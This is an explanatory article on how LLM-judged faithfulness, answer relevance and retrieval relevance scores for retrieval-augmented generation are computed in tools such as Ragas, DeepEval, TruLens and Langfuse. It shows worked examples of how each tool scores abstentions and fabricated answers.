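# What LLM-judged scores for faithfulness, answer relevance and retrieval relevance measure, and how they treat a system that says the information is missing

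## How a language model is used to grade another system's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses them to write a reply to a question. This lets people ask about company reports, manuals or case law that the model was not trained on. A RAG system may answer thousands of questions for which nobody has written down the right answer, so developers often use a second language model to grade the replies. The second model scores whether the reply agrees with the passages, whether it addresses the question, and whether the passages are relevant to the question. These scores are fairly easy to interpret when the reply is an ordinary answer, but much harder when the documents do not contain the answer and the reply says so.

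### From question to reply

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word pieces and built a system from a retriever and a generator. The retriever converts the question and each piece into lists of numbers, then picks the few pieces whose numbers best match the question's. The generator, a language model, receives the question and those pieces and writes the reply.

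Lewis and colleagues trained the two parts together, but Es, James and colleagues noted in *Ragas* (2023), the paper behind a widely used grading tool of the same name, that it also works to simply paste the passages into the input of a ready-made language model. In a tutorial from LangChain, a company that makes software for building on language models, the program cuts a few blog posts into short pieces, fetches the six closest to the question, and pastes them in below some instructions. The instructions tell the model to use these documents, write at most three sentences, and say so if it doesn't know the answer. A reply that declines to answer may therefore be what the developer asked for rather than a malfunction.

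The context is the set of passages retrieved for a question and shown to the model. The model can also answer from outside the context. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, because the generator had learned some facts in training. They counted this as an advantage, which it is for a trivia quiz, but it is a concern for someone asking what a particular contract says, because a reader can't tell from the text whether the model recalled the answer from training or made it up.

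### Why developers turned to a judge

Lewis and colleagues scored most of their question answering by exact match, which gives a reply 1 if it is identical to a known answer and 0 otherwise, usually after a program has removed differences in capitalization and punctuation. This works well for answers of one or two words but badly for free-form replies, since "Revenue came to €40m" scores 0 against "40 million euros". Looser measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a reply shares with a reference answer, but the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes them as often unreliable for long replies, correlating weakly or inconsistently with human ratings.

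In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". They tested whether a strong language model could replace human raters, an approach they named "LLM-as-a-judge". On general chat questions, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. That result did a lot to make the practice accepted, although choosing the better of two chat replies is a different task from checking a reply against a document. Databricks, a data-software company, argues in its documentation for using a model on the second task because human raters cannot check replies against thousands of words of context well at scale.

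A judge here is a language model plus written instructions. The LangChain tutorial gives the judge the role of a teacher marking a quiz. The prompt contains the texts to compare, the criteria, and an instruction to write an explanation followed by a verdict of true or false. Other tools use grades from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 5. The score therefore depends on the model used as the judge and on the wording of the criteria.

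In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Gan, Yu and colleagues thought this dependence was part of the reason researchers had been slow to adopt judges. In 582 conference papers on RAG published since autumn 2022, the older measures still dominated, though papers using judges were becoming more common. Researchers now try to specify the settings. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, reports scores from version 0.4 of Ragas with GPT-5.1 as judge and randomness turned off. The same input should then return the same grade, though that grade may still be wrong.

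### Grading with and without a known answer

A reference-based score compares the reply with an answer established beforehand. Either a judge model or a word-counting program can make the comparison. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how well models write replies from supplied passages, GPT-4.1 receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and returns 1 if the reply is consistent with the reference and 0 if not. A reference-free score uses no established answer, so the judge works only with what the system was given and what it produced.

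A judge can compare a reply with a reference answer or with the context. A person, or sometimes another model, has to prepare the reference answer for each question in advance, whereas the context is a by-product of running the system. Es and colleagues said they chose reference-free evaluation because people who build RAG systems usually have no reference answers. Reference-free evaluation also lets developers score live traffic, the questions that real users have just asked, as LangChain's *Application-specific evaluation approaches* recommends.

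The drawback is that the judge isn't given the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, grading each pair twice with the order swapped. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 gradings. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3. Maths is a hard test, and models have improved greatly since 2023, but improving the judge does not supply a fact that is missing from its input. Es and colleagues described their scores as proxies for correctness. A reply that repeats a misprint in the firm's annual report, for example, is wrong even though it agrees perfectly with its context.

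A reference-free judge also receives no label recording whether the question can be answered. Whoever writes a reference answer has to decide this, because for some questions the correct reference is "the documents do not contain the answer". Without a reference answer, the judge must work it out from the context, if its prompt includes the context.

### The three scores

Each run of a RAG system leaves behind a question, a context and a reply. Comparing them two at a time gives three scores.

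Faithfulness measures how far the statements in the reply agree with the passages in the context. Answer relevance compares the reply with the question to judge whether it addresses what the person wanted to know, regardless of whether it is true. Retrieval relevance compares the context with the question and ignores the reply, so it evaluates only the retriever.

A team at the company TruEra presented these three comparisons as the "RAG Triad" in July 2023, according to Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025), and built them into TruLens, an open-source toolkit. TruLens' *The RAG Triad* shows the question, context and reply as the corners of a triangle, with one check along each edge. Es and colleagues published the same three comparisons in September 2023, and *ARES* (2023), an academic framework, followed in November with much the same set.

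The idea spread quickly to commercial tools. Microsoft (2025) recommends what it calls "reference-free RAG triad evaluators" for testing agents that search company documents, and DeepEval's *Using the RAG Triad for RAG evaluation* presents the trio as a way to find out which part of a system needs work. Poor retrieval relevance, on that account, points to how the developer cut up and indexed the documents, poor faithfulness to the choice of language model, and poor answer relevance to the instructions given to that model. The names, unfortunately, did not travel as well as the idea:

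| Source | Reply with context | Reply with question | Context with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Es and colleagues | faithfulness | answer relevance | context relevance |
| TruLens | groundedness | answer relevance | context relevance |
| LangChain | groundedness | relevance | retrieval relevance |
| DeepEval | faithfulness | answer relevancy | contextual relevancy |
| Microsoft | groundedness | relevance | retrieval |

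Amazon Web Services' *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* lists faithfulness and context relevance but no metric called answer relevance. It lists helpfulness and completeness instead, along with a separate "refusal" score for how evasive a reply is.

DeepEval's guide treats faithfulness and groundedness as two names for one concept, and both do compare the same texts. But two scores with the same name can follow different rules. Es and colleagues explicitly exclude factual accuracy from answer relevance, while Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* lists accuracy among the things its relevance score assesses.

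### Claims, abstentions and fabrications

A reply may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so several tools split it into claims, which are short factual statements that a judge can check separately. Es and colleagues have a language model turn each sentence of the reply into one or more claims. Snowflake describes a similar step in TruLens, after which a model removes claims with no factual content. "The firm earned 40 million euros and employs 310 people" yields two claims. It is less clear how to treat "The report does not state research spending", which is about the document rather than the firm.

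A reply like that one, which says that the information is missing, is an abstention. Researchers define abstention differently. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to count "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty and replies that point out a problem with the question as abstentions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of how RAG systems decline, classifies replies that reject the question's premise separately. Such replies made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions when the models had no retrieval, and 13.8% after a single round of retrieval. Defining an abstention narrowly, as a reply that says the information is missing, keeps these cases separate.

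A question is answerable if the context supplied contains its answer. When a system abstains by saying the information is missing, the abstention is needless if the question is answerable and correct if it is not. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures needless abstention with an "over-abstention rate", the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. Needless abstention does happen in practice. In a pilot run for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), the retrieved context contained the right answer in a third of one commercial system's failures, and the system either abstained or answered incorrectly.

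Because the definition depends on the retrieved context, a reply that the information is missing can be a correct abstention even when the report contains the answer. If the answer is on page 90 and the retriever fetched only page 12, the reply is correct because page 12 does not contain it. The user still doesn't get the answer, but the retriever caused that failure, not the model that wrote the reply.

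The alternative to abstaining is often to make something up. A fabrication is a specific answer that the context does not support, given as if it were established. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) uses a slightly narrower definition. Its experiment removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each dataset, so that the system should refuse to answer, and counted unsupported answers as hallucinations only if they were also incorrect. It counted correct unsupported answers separately. Fabrication covers both, because someone who relies on the documents cannot tell which unsupported answers are correct.

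### Five replies to two questions

In an invented example, the retriever has fetched one page from a firm's 2025 report. The page gives the firm's revenue (40 million euros) and number of employees (310), but does not mention research spending. Question 1 is how much the firm spent on research, and Question 2 is what its revenue was.

| | Question | Reply | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1: research spending | "The report does not state research spending." | correct abstention |
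| (b) | 1: research spending | "Research spending was 6 million euros." | fabrication; the page is silent |
| (c) | 2: revenue | "Revenue was 55 million euros." | fabrication; the page contradicts it |
| (d) | 2: revenue | "The report does not state revenue." | needless abstention |
| (e) | 1: research spending | "The report does not state research spending. Revenue was 40 million euros." | correct abstention, plus a supported fact that nobody asked for |

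Replies (a) and (d) differ only in the item they name, so a reader has to check the page to tell which is right and which is wrong. Reply (b) might be true if the firm did spend 6 million euros and reported it somewhere else, but (c) contradicts the page. Readers could disagree about whether the extra sentence in (e) is helpful or padding.

None of the five answers gives the user a figure they could safely rely on for what they asked. Which one should a good scoring method rank highest?

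## Faithfulness: supported by the source, or merely not contradicted by it

Replies (b) and (c) in the example are both fabrications, and some tools give both a faithfulness score of zero. Others give full marks to (b), the invented research budget, because the page has no information about research spending and so nothing that conflicts with the figure.

The tools differ in how they treat a claim that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) explains that a judge comparing two texts typically labels a claim as entailed (the source implies it), contradicted or neutral. In every tool, entailed claims raise the faithfulness score and contradicted claims lower it. Neutral claims lower the score if the tool requires the source to support each claim, but raise it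 if the tool only requires that the source not contradict the claim.

### Ragas: counting the claims that the context supports

Es and colleagues call a reply faithful if its claims can be inferred from the context. They measure this with two requests to a language model. The first splits the reply into claims, which they call statements. (The model also receives the question, presumably because a reply like "40 million euros" isn't a statement by itself.) In the second, the model receives the context and the list of statements. For each one it writes a brief explanation, then answers Yes or No to whether the context supports it. The score is

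F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge marked Yes. There is no third verdict, so a neutral claim has to be a No.

The tool's current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, keeps this procedure and gives an example. The context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. The reply gives his birthplace as Germany and his birth date as 20 March 1879. Only one of these two statements is supported, so the score is 0.5. The two rules agree here because the wrong date contradicts the context.

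Another example on the same page shows that a claim can count as "inferred" from the context even when the inference needs outside knowledge. The context gives the date of the First AFL–NFL World Championship Game but never uses the words "Super Bowl". The reply gives the same date for the first Super Bowl and scores 1.0, so the judge must have known that these were the same game.

Other tools set stricter or looser limits on what the judge may bring to the task. In Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, the context has to state or directly imply the claim, and world knowledge does not count as support. A judge that took this literally would fail the Super Bowl reply. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering in companies, instructs its judge to mark common knowledge as supported. It also gives half a point to a claim if the passages contain related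 evidence that does not fully confirm it:

score = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / all claims

These are all versions of the support rule. Reply (b) makes one claim, and the page has no evidence for it, so the reply should score 0 under each version.

### DeepEval: subtracting the claims that the context contradicts

DeepEval also extracts claims and reports the fraction that are truthful. But DeepEval's *Faithfulness* defines a truthful claim as one that does not contradict any facts in the context.

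A user of the tool, eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, sets out the steps. A language model first extracts "truths", meaning factual statements, from the context, and then extracts claims from the reply. It compares each claim with the context and marks it "yes" if the two are consistent, "no" if the context directly contradicts the claim, and "idk" (I don't know) if the context has nothing to judge it by. By default, only the "no" verdicts lower the score:

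score = (total − no) / total

A developer can switch on a setting called `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, and the formula becomes

score = (total − no − idk) / total

This leaves only the "yes" verdicts in the numerator, so the setting turns the contradiction rule into the support rule. It is off by default.

DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric* documents a developer's port of DeepEval's metric from its source file to the programming language Elixir. The default score is again the number of supported and "idk" claims divided by the total number of claims. In the page's example of an "idk", the context states that an interface supports JSON, and the reply adds that it also supports XML. The XML claim counts as faithful, even though the page recommends the metric for ensuring that replies don't go beyond the provided context.

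DeepEval's own documentation is also inconsistent. According to its FAQ, the metric rewards only claims that the context supports, so a true claim that is missing from the context counts as unfaithful. The metric behaves this way when `penalize_ambiguous_claims` is switched on, but by default it doesn't penalize such claims. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, wrote in older documentation that the metric was "more concerned with contradictions", but its *Faithfulness* documentation for the hosted platform describes a check of how many claims the context supports.

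Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, a guide to using Ragas in the company's monitoring product, makes the reverse mistake. It describes the Ragas score as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total, which would give higher scores to replies with a larger share of contradictions. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) does note that DeepEval's metric, unlike the Ragas one, emphasizes contradictions. But a developer who relied on the tools' own pages could easily think the two scores were interchangeable.

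### Twenty claims and a table of contents

eyanpen came across the difference while testing a system that answers questions about the technical standards for 5G phone networks. The question was how the network sets up a data session. The system gave a detailed answer about what each network component does, but the retriever had supplied only entries from tables of contents, such as the fact that a document has a section called "Session Management". The judge marked all 20 claims "idk". The score was (20 − 0) / 20 = 1.00, and the tool's automatic explanation stated that the reply fully aligned with the context. With the setting switched on, the same verdicts give (20 − 0 − 20) / 20 = 0.00.

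This is one user's report, and another judge might have marked some of those claims differently. But any reply whose claims are all marked "idk" scores 1.00 by default.

*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) describes two other options for neutral claims. Some systems give an "unsure" verdict half a point, and others leave it out of the calculation. The table applies each option to eyanpen's 20 claims and to an invented reply with ten claims, of which the context supports four, contradicts one and does not address five.

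| Neutral claims get | Formula | 20 neutral claims | 4 supported, 5 neutral, 1 contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| no credit (support rule) | supported / all | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| half credit | (supported + 0.5 × neutral) / all | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| no place in the count | supported / (supported + contradicted) | undefined | 0.80 |
| full credit (contradiction rule) | (supported + neutral) / all | 1.00 | 0.90 |

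The scores under the support rule and the contradiction rule always differ by the share of neutral claims, those the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two scores are nearly the same for a system that keeps to its documents. They differ more when the model adds material of its own, which it has most reason to do when retrieval has failed. An irrelevant passage rarely contradicts anything, so under the contradiction rule a bad retriever can keep the score high for a model that makes things up. If the context is empty, no claim can lose a point under that rule.

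DeepEval now offers two further modes, which hand some or all of the judging to a model called Jev. In the "hybrid" mode, a language model still extracts the claims, and Jev answers a yes/no question about each. A claim counts as truthful if Jev's probability of "yes" is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline if it is in between.

The other mode, `system_one`, drops the extraction of claims. Jev receives the whole reply and the context, and answers three questions:

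- Does the context support every factual claim in the reply? (weight 2)
- Is the reply free of claims that contradict the context? (weight 1)
- How much of the reply is grounded in the context, from fabricated to fully grounded? (weight 1)

Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1, and the score is their weighted mean. If Jev judged the table-of-contents case correctly and with complete confidence, the answers would be 0, 1 and 0, for a score of (2×0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. That is below DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5, so the reply would fail in this mode, although it gets a perfect score in the default mode.

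But the first question is very strict, because it covers every claim. Suppose a reply makes 20 claims, 19 supported and one neutral, and Jev rates the grounding at 0.95. The score is (0 + 1 + 0.95) / 4, or about 0.49, which narrowly fails. Under the support rule, the same reply scores 0.95.

Assuming that the judge makes no mistakes, the two fabrications from the example score as follows:

| Reply | Support rule | Contradiction rule | DeepEval's three questions |
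|---|---|---|---|
| (b) "Research spending was 6 million euros"; the page is silent | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (c) "Revenue was 55 million euros"; the page gives 40 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contradiction rule flags only (c). The scores for (a), (d) and (e) depend on whether the tool counts a statement about the document as a claim.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers who study automatic summaries have long separated these two kinds of error. They call content that the source does not support a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that can't be inferred from the source.

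*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) narrowed the first definition. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. If an article gives 2019 as the year the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, that addition is an extrinsic hallucination.

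In these terms, (c) is intrinsic and (b) is extrinsic. The support rule penalizes both kinds, and the contradiction rule penalizes only the intrinsic kind as the survey defines it. Under the 2020 definition, the contradiction rule may miss some intrinsic errors too. One summary that Maynez and colleagues examined called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article named him as a likely candidate and did not confirm that he had ever held the office. They classed this as intrinsic because the model had misrepresented a person in the article, but a judge looking for a direct contradiction might well mark it "idk".

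The terms have since acquired another meaning. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, assesses extrinsic hallucination by comparing a model's output with its training data instead of with a supplied document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces this shift and, following the new usage, classifies RAGTruth, a collection of annotated RAG replies, as "intrinsic". But RAGTruth labels both conflicts with the source and "baseless" additions to it, and the additions would be extrinsic under the older definition. Readers therefore need to check which definition a tool's makers use when they say it detects intrinsic hallucinations.

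The available counts suggest that additions are very common, so the contradiction rule would miss most of what annotators marked. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, five per article, including one by a journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, most of them extrinsic. RAGTruth shows the same pattern for newer models. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) gives two sets of counts from RAGTruth, and baseless information outnumbers conflict in both, by roughly 29,000 to 2,300 in one and 11,800 to 6,200 in the other.

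### When the support rule is too strict

The main argument for the contradiction rule is that additions are not always errors. According to the 2022 survey, an extrinsic hallucination can be true and make a text more informative. Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable if they produce better summaries that are factual given background knowledge. One of their models added the year 2016 to a summary about the London mayoral election. The year wasn't in the article, but it was correct, and the human-written summary had added it too.

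*FaithBench* (2024), another test of summaries, has a separate category for such cases. It calls a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. It calls an extrinsic addition "unwanted" only if the addition is also not factual. A strict support rule would lower the reply's score equally for both.

Judges also mark down sentences that add very little. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested replies to three-part questions for which the supplied material often covered only some of the parts. He checked 20 replies by hand and judged five free of unsupported claims. Ragas, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, scored all 20 below 1, and no cut-off separated those five from the rest. The judge counted everything the material did not state as unsupported, including advice, sums worked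 out from the material's figures, and statements that the information was missing. Mohammadi did not consider this a flaw in Ragas, since the tool measures whether a reply stays within its context. But a score of 0.8 might mean that one of five claims was an invented fact, or that one was a harmless suggestion to contact the admissions office.

A judge can also treat a summary of the context as unconfirmed. In another of eyanpen's cases, the context described in detail how the network components work together, and the reply said in general terms that the process involves close cooperation among several of them. The judge marked this claim "idk" because the context didn't directly confirm the overall description. By default this didn't lower the score, but it would have with `penalize_ambiguous_claims` switched on.

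In Meshkov's invented example, a technical support reply suggests restarting the router, checking the cables and checking the account balance, but only the first two are in the documentation. The reply scores 0.67 under the support rule, while Meshkov thinks an expert would give it 0.8 or 0.9.

Some evidence also suggests that "neutral" is a less reliable verdict than "contradiction". *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) used a small classifier to label texts as entailed, neutral or contradictory. Around 2,700 faithful texts received an entailment score near zero, and almost all of these were labelled neutral. Nearly all the texts labelled contradictory were unfaithful. Current language models understand text far better than that classifier and presumably recognize more of the support that is there. The paper's method subtracts the contradiction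 score from the entailment score, so a neutral text scores near zero, whereas DeepEval gives it full marks by default.

Contradicted claims may also do more harm than neutral ones. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) treats them as more severe because they correspond to incorrect legal information. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024) adapted DeepEval's metric to look for contradictions and dropped the averaging, so a single contradicted claim makes the whole answer inaccurate. That seems sensible in law, where correct statements elsewhere in the answer don't make up for a wrong filing deadline. But the greater harm is a reason to penalize contradictions more heavily, not a reason to leave neutral claims unpenalized.

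### When the contradiction rule is too lenient

The contradiction rule works well if what models add to the source is mostly true. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The models in that study date from 2020 or earlier and had much less knowledge than current ones, so the figure would probably be lower now for questions of general knowledge. But many RAG systems answer questions about contracts, internal policies and other private documents. If the firm's research budget wasn't in a model's training data, any figure the model adds for it is a guess.

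A true addition can still be a problem. Es and colleagues wanted faithfulness to ensure that the context can justify the answer, and the context can't justify something it doesn't contain. The 2022 survey reports that additions can help, but that most researchers still treat them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

The contradiction rule can also miss exaggeration. When Mohammadi instructed models to answer only from the material, they rarely added new facts but sometimes overstated what it said. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The first statement doesn't rule out the second, so a judge looking for direct contradictions could accept the second, and an applicant might give up on a programme that would have accepted a 6. Under the support rule, the judge should mark the claim unsupported, although such cases were the hardest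 to label for both the judge and Mohammadi.

A faithfulness prompt can also make the rule depend on the task. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models favour their own answers when they act as judges. Its prompt instructed each judge to call a response unfaithful "only when" it clearly contradicts the context, or when the task implies that the response must be based on the context, as a summary must. For other tasks, the model being judged may use its own knowledge, even if nobody can verify it. Read literally, the second condition would make every summary unfaithful. The prompt was presumably meant to apply the support rule to summaries and the contradiction rule to everything else.

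The same study instead asked its human raters how much of the information in the output is in the input or the retrieved passages, or follows easily from them by common sense. This is a support rule, with an extra option for requests that don't call for faithfulness to any text. The difference in wording could therefore explain part of any disagreement between judges and raters on faithfulness.

It is reasonable to choose the rule by task, and for most RAG systems that means the support rule. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats any content without a basis in the source as unwanted in tasks that are strictly bound to their input. A developer sets such a task by telling the model to use only the supplied documents. The contradiction rule fits an assistant that uses documents as a supplement, such as a cooking helper that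 looks up a recipe and is free to suggest a substitute for buttermilk.

### Faithful replies can be false

Neither rule tests whether a claim is true, so a reply passes both if it repeats an error in the source and fails both if it corrects the error. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context wrongly says Google was founded in 2001. A reply with the correct year, 1998, contradicts the context and scores 0 under either rule.

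For the same reason, a claim that contradicts the source is wrong only if the source is right. A legal assistant will lose points for stating the current law if its retriever fetches a repealed statute. Even if the figure in reply (b) were true, the support rule would still give it 0 and the contradiction rule 1, and both scores would be the same if the model had guessed 60 million.

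## Answer relevance: whether the reply addresses the question

A reply can be faithful and still useless. If someone asks how much the firm spent on research and the system replies that the firm employs 310 people, the reply gets full marks for faithfulness because the page supports its only claim. Answer relevance is meant to catch such replies. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* describes them as the most common failure in question-answering systems, ahead of wrong facts, but gives no figures.

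Developers have built the score in three ways, and the same reply can pass under one and fail under another.

### Working back from the reply to the question

Ragas has a language model write a question that the reply would answer, rather than asking a judge whether the reply is relevant. Es and colleagues used the prompt "Generate a question for the given answer", which leaves out the real question. Ragas repeats this a few times and measures how close the generated questions are to the real one. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* explains that if a reply addresses the question, it should be possible to reconstruct the question from the reply alone.

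To compare two questions, Ragas converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then takes their cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The score is the average:

AR = (1/N) × [cos(E(g₁), E(q)) + … + cos(E(g_N), E(q))]

where q is the real question, g₁ to g_N are the generated questions, E stands for the embedding of a question, and N is three by default. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula.

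Take reply (b), "Research spending was 6 million euros", to the question "How much did the firm spend on research?" A model might generate these three questions (the similarities are invented):

| Generated question | Similarity to the real question |
|---|---|
| "How much did the company spend on research?" | 0.97 |
| "How much was research spending?" | 0.94 |
| "What was the research budget in euros?" | 0.85 |

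The score is (0.97 + 0.94 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.92. (Ragas has a separate rule that sets evasive replies to 0.)

### Counting the relevant statements

DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* describes a method much like the tool's faithfulness score. A language model extracts every statement in the reply and decides whether each is relevant to the question:

score = relevant statements / all statements

Reply (b) makes one statement, which is about research spending, so it scores 1. Suppose someone asks for the firm's revenue and gets "Revenue was 40 million euros. The firm employs 310 people." One of the two statements is relevant, so the score is 0.5, which just reaches the default pass mark.

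The same reply would fail in the `system_one` mode, where Jev judges whether every statement is relevant (weight 2), whether the reply directly addresses the user's question (weight 1), and how much of the reply is relevant (weight 1). The ideal answers for this reply are 0, 1 and 0.5, which give a score of (2×0 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375.

DeepEval's default formula counts only the statements a reply contains, so leaving out part of the answer doesn't lower the score. Ragas' documentation gives the example of a user who asks where France is and what its capital is. The reply "France is in western Europe" answers half of the question, but DeepEval's formula gives it 1 because its only statement is relevant.

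### Asking for a verdict

TruLens and Langfuse give a judge the question and the reply and ask it to grade how relevant the reply is to the question. The TruLens prompt that Snowflake published uses a scale from 0 to 3. A reply gets 0 if it is relevant to no part of the question or only seems relevant, a higher score the more parts it covers, and 3 if it answers the entire question.

Langfuse's judge returns yes or no. A reply fails if it answers a related but different question, or only part of a multi-part question. Langfuse prefers a binary verdict because nobody defines the difference between a 3 and a 4 clearly enough for judges to apply it consistently. It also warns that judges tend to favour long, confident and well-formatted replies, so it instructs the judge to ignore style, length and factual correctness.

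The table shows the score each method should give each of four replies if the judge follows its instructions literally. Ragas scores depend on the embeddings, so the table lists them only as "high" or "lower".

| Asked for | Reply | Ragas | DeepEval | TruLens | Langfuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| research spending | "Research spending was 6 million euros." (invented) | high | 1 | 3, or 0 if the judge thinks it false | yes |
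| research spending | "The firm employs 310 people." | lower | 0 | 0 | no |
| revenue | "Revenue was 40 million euros. The firm employs 310 people." | lower | 0.5 | 3 | yes |
| location and capital of France | "France is in western Europe." | lower | 1 | 1 or 2 | no |

All four methods catch the reply about employees, which is the failure the score is meant to detect. But DeepEval and Langfuse rank the last two replies in opposite orders, because DeepEval penalizes only extra material and Langfuse only missing parts.

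### An invented figure can score as well as a true one

Suppose the firm spent 4 million euros on research, so that reply (b), which says 6 million, is wrong. A model asked to write questions for reply (b) and for the correct reply, "Research spending was 4 million euros", would probably write the same ones, since a question about an amount doesn't contain the amount. Both replies would therefore score about 0.92 in Ragas. Both would also get 1 from DeepEval and a yes from Langfuse.

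This follows from the definition, which doesn't cover whether the reply is true. DeepEval's FAQ warns that a reply can be on topic and still contain hallucinations. The score works as defined when it passes (b), but someone who reads 0.92 as a sign of a good answer will be misled.

An experiment in *RESIN* (2026) shows that the score may fall little when a system loses much of its evidence. RESIN splits a complex scientific question into smaller ones and searches for each separately. When a single search replaced these, the share of claims in the reference answers that the retrieved passages supported fell from 89.3% to 42.3%. The Ragas answer relevance score fell much less, from 77.0 to 70.0 out of 100, as the replies stayed mostly on topic. The single search also fetched less material overall, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drops came from not splitting the question or from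 having less material.

High relevance scores are therefore weak evidence that a system works. Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Legal Question Answering over Indian Supreme Court Judgments*, tested three language models on three areas of law, and DeepEval's answer relevance scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.92. They took this consistency as a sign that their prompts, which vary with the type of question, keep replies aligned with what the user asked. They may be right, but they reported no scores without those prompts for comparison. No legal expert reviewed the answers, and a system that misstated the rulings could have got similar scores.

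### How could the judge know that a reply is false?

Snowflake writes that its definition of answer relevance doesn't include correctness, and that an incorrect answer can still score as perfectly relevant. The TruLens prompt in the same post seems to conflict with this, because the judge is instructed to give 0 to a reply that is "confidently FALSE".

The judge gets no reference answer, and it doesn't need the context to compare the reply with the question. (The template printed in the post has a slot labelled "CONTEXT" where the reply should go, probably copied by mistake from the template for retrieval relevance.) So unless a reply contradicts itself, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training to spot a false reply. It can reject "The capital of France is Lyon" this way, but it can't check a figure for an unpublished research budget, so it can only let the figure pass or guess.

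*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges are often better at recognizing correct answers than incorrect ones. It addressed this by having the judge answer the question first and use that answer as a reference. Judges then caught many more wrong replies when their own answers were right, but did worse than before when their own answers were wrong, since they could mark down a correct reply for disagreeing with them.

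The instruction about false replies could therefore make TruLens scores depend on the subject. The judge would take points off for a false statement about a famous city, but probably not for an equally false one about an internal policy. A judge with outdated knowledge might give 0 to a correct reply, such as one that names a chief executive appointed after the judge was trained. It seems better to leave truth out of this score and check it separately.

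### Length, wording and the choice of embeddings

Even a short, direct and correct reply rarely gets a perfect score from Ragas. In the documentation's example, the user asks when the first Super Bowl took place and the reply gives the date. The reply scores 0.9165 because the wording of the generated questions doesn't exactly match the user's.

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe *ragR*, a package for the programming language R with its own version of the Ragas scores. They had two people rate replies to 30 questions about an anatomy textbook and 30 about a policy brief. Both raters judged all 60 replies fully relevant, meaning that each directly addressed the question and gave the requested information. The automatic score was 0.75 or lower for three of the anatomy replies and six of the policy replies. Something other than relevance, as these raters understood it, must have lowered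 those scores.

Extra material can lower the score. If a reply gives both revenue and the number of employees, the model may generate questions about both, which are less similar to a question about revenue alone. In DeepEval, introductions, caveats and digressions lower the score even when the core answer is right. Some of them should, but a caveat such as "This figure excludes the Spanish subsidiary" could be the most important sentence in a reply about revenue. Whether it lowers the score depends on whether the judge considers it relevant.

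Very short replies can also score badly in Ragas. "6 million euros" fully answers the question about research spending, but a model that is given only the reply, as in the original prompt, has no indication that it concerns research. It might generate "How much did it cost?", which isn't very similar to the real question. A system that repeats the user's words in every reply would therefore have an advantage over one that gives only the figure.

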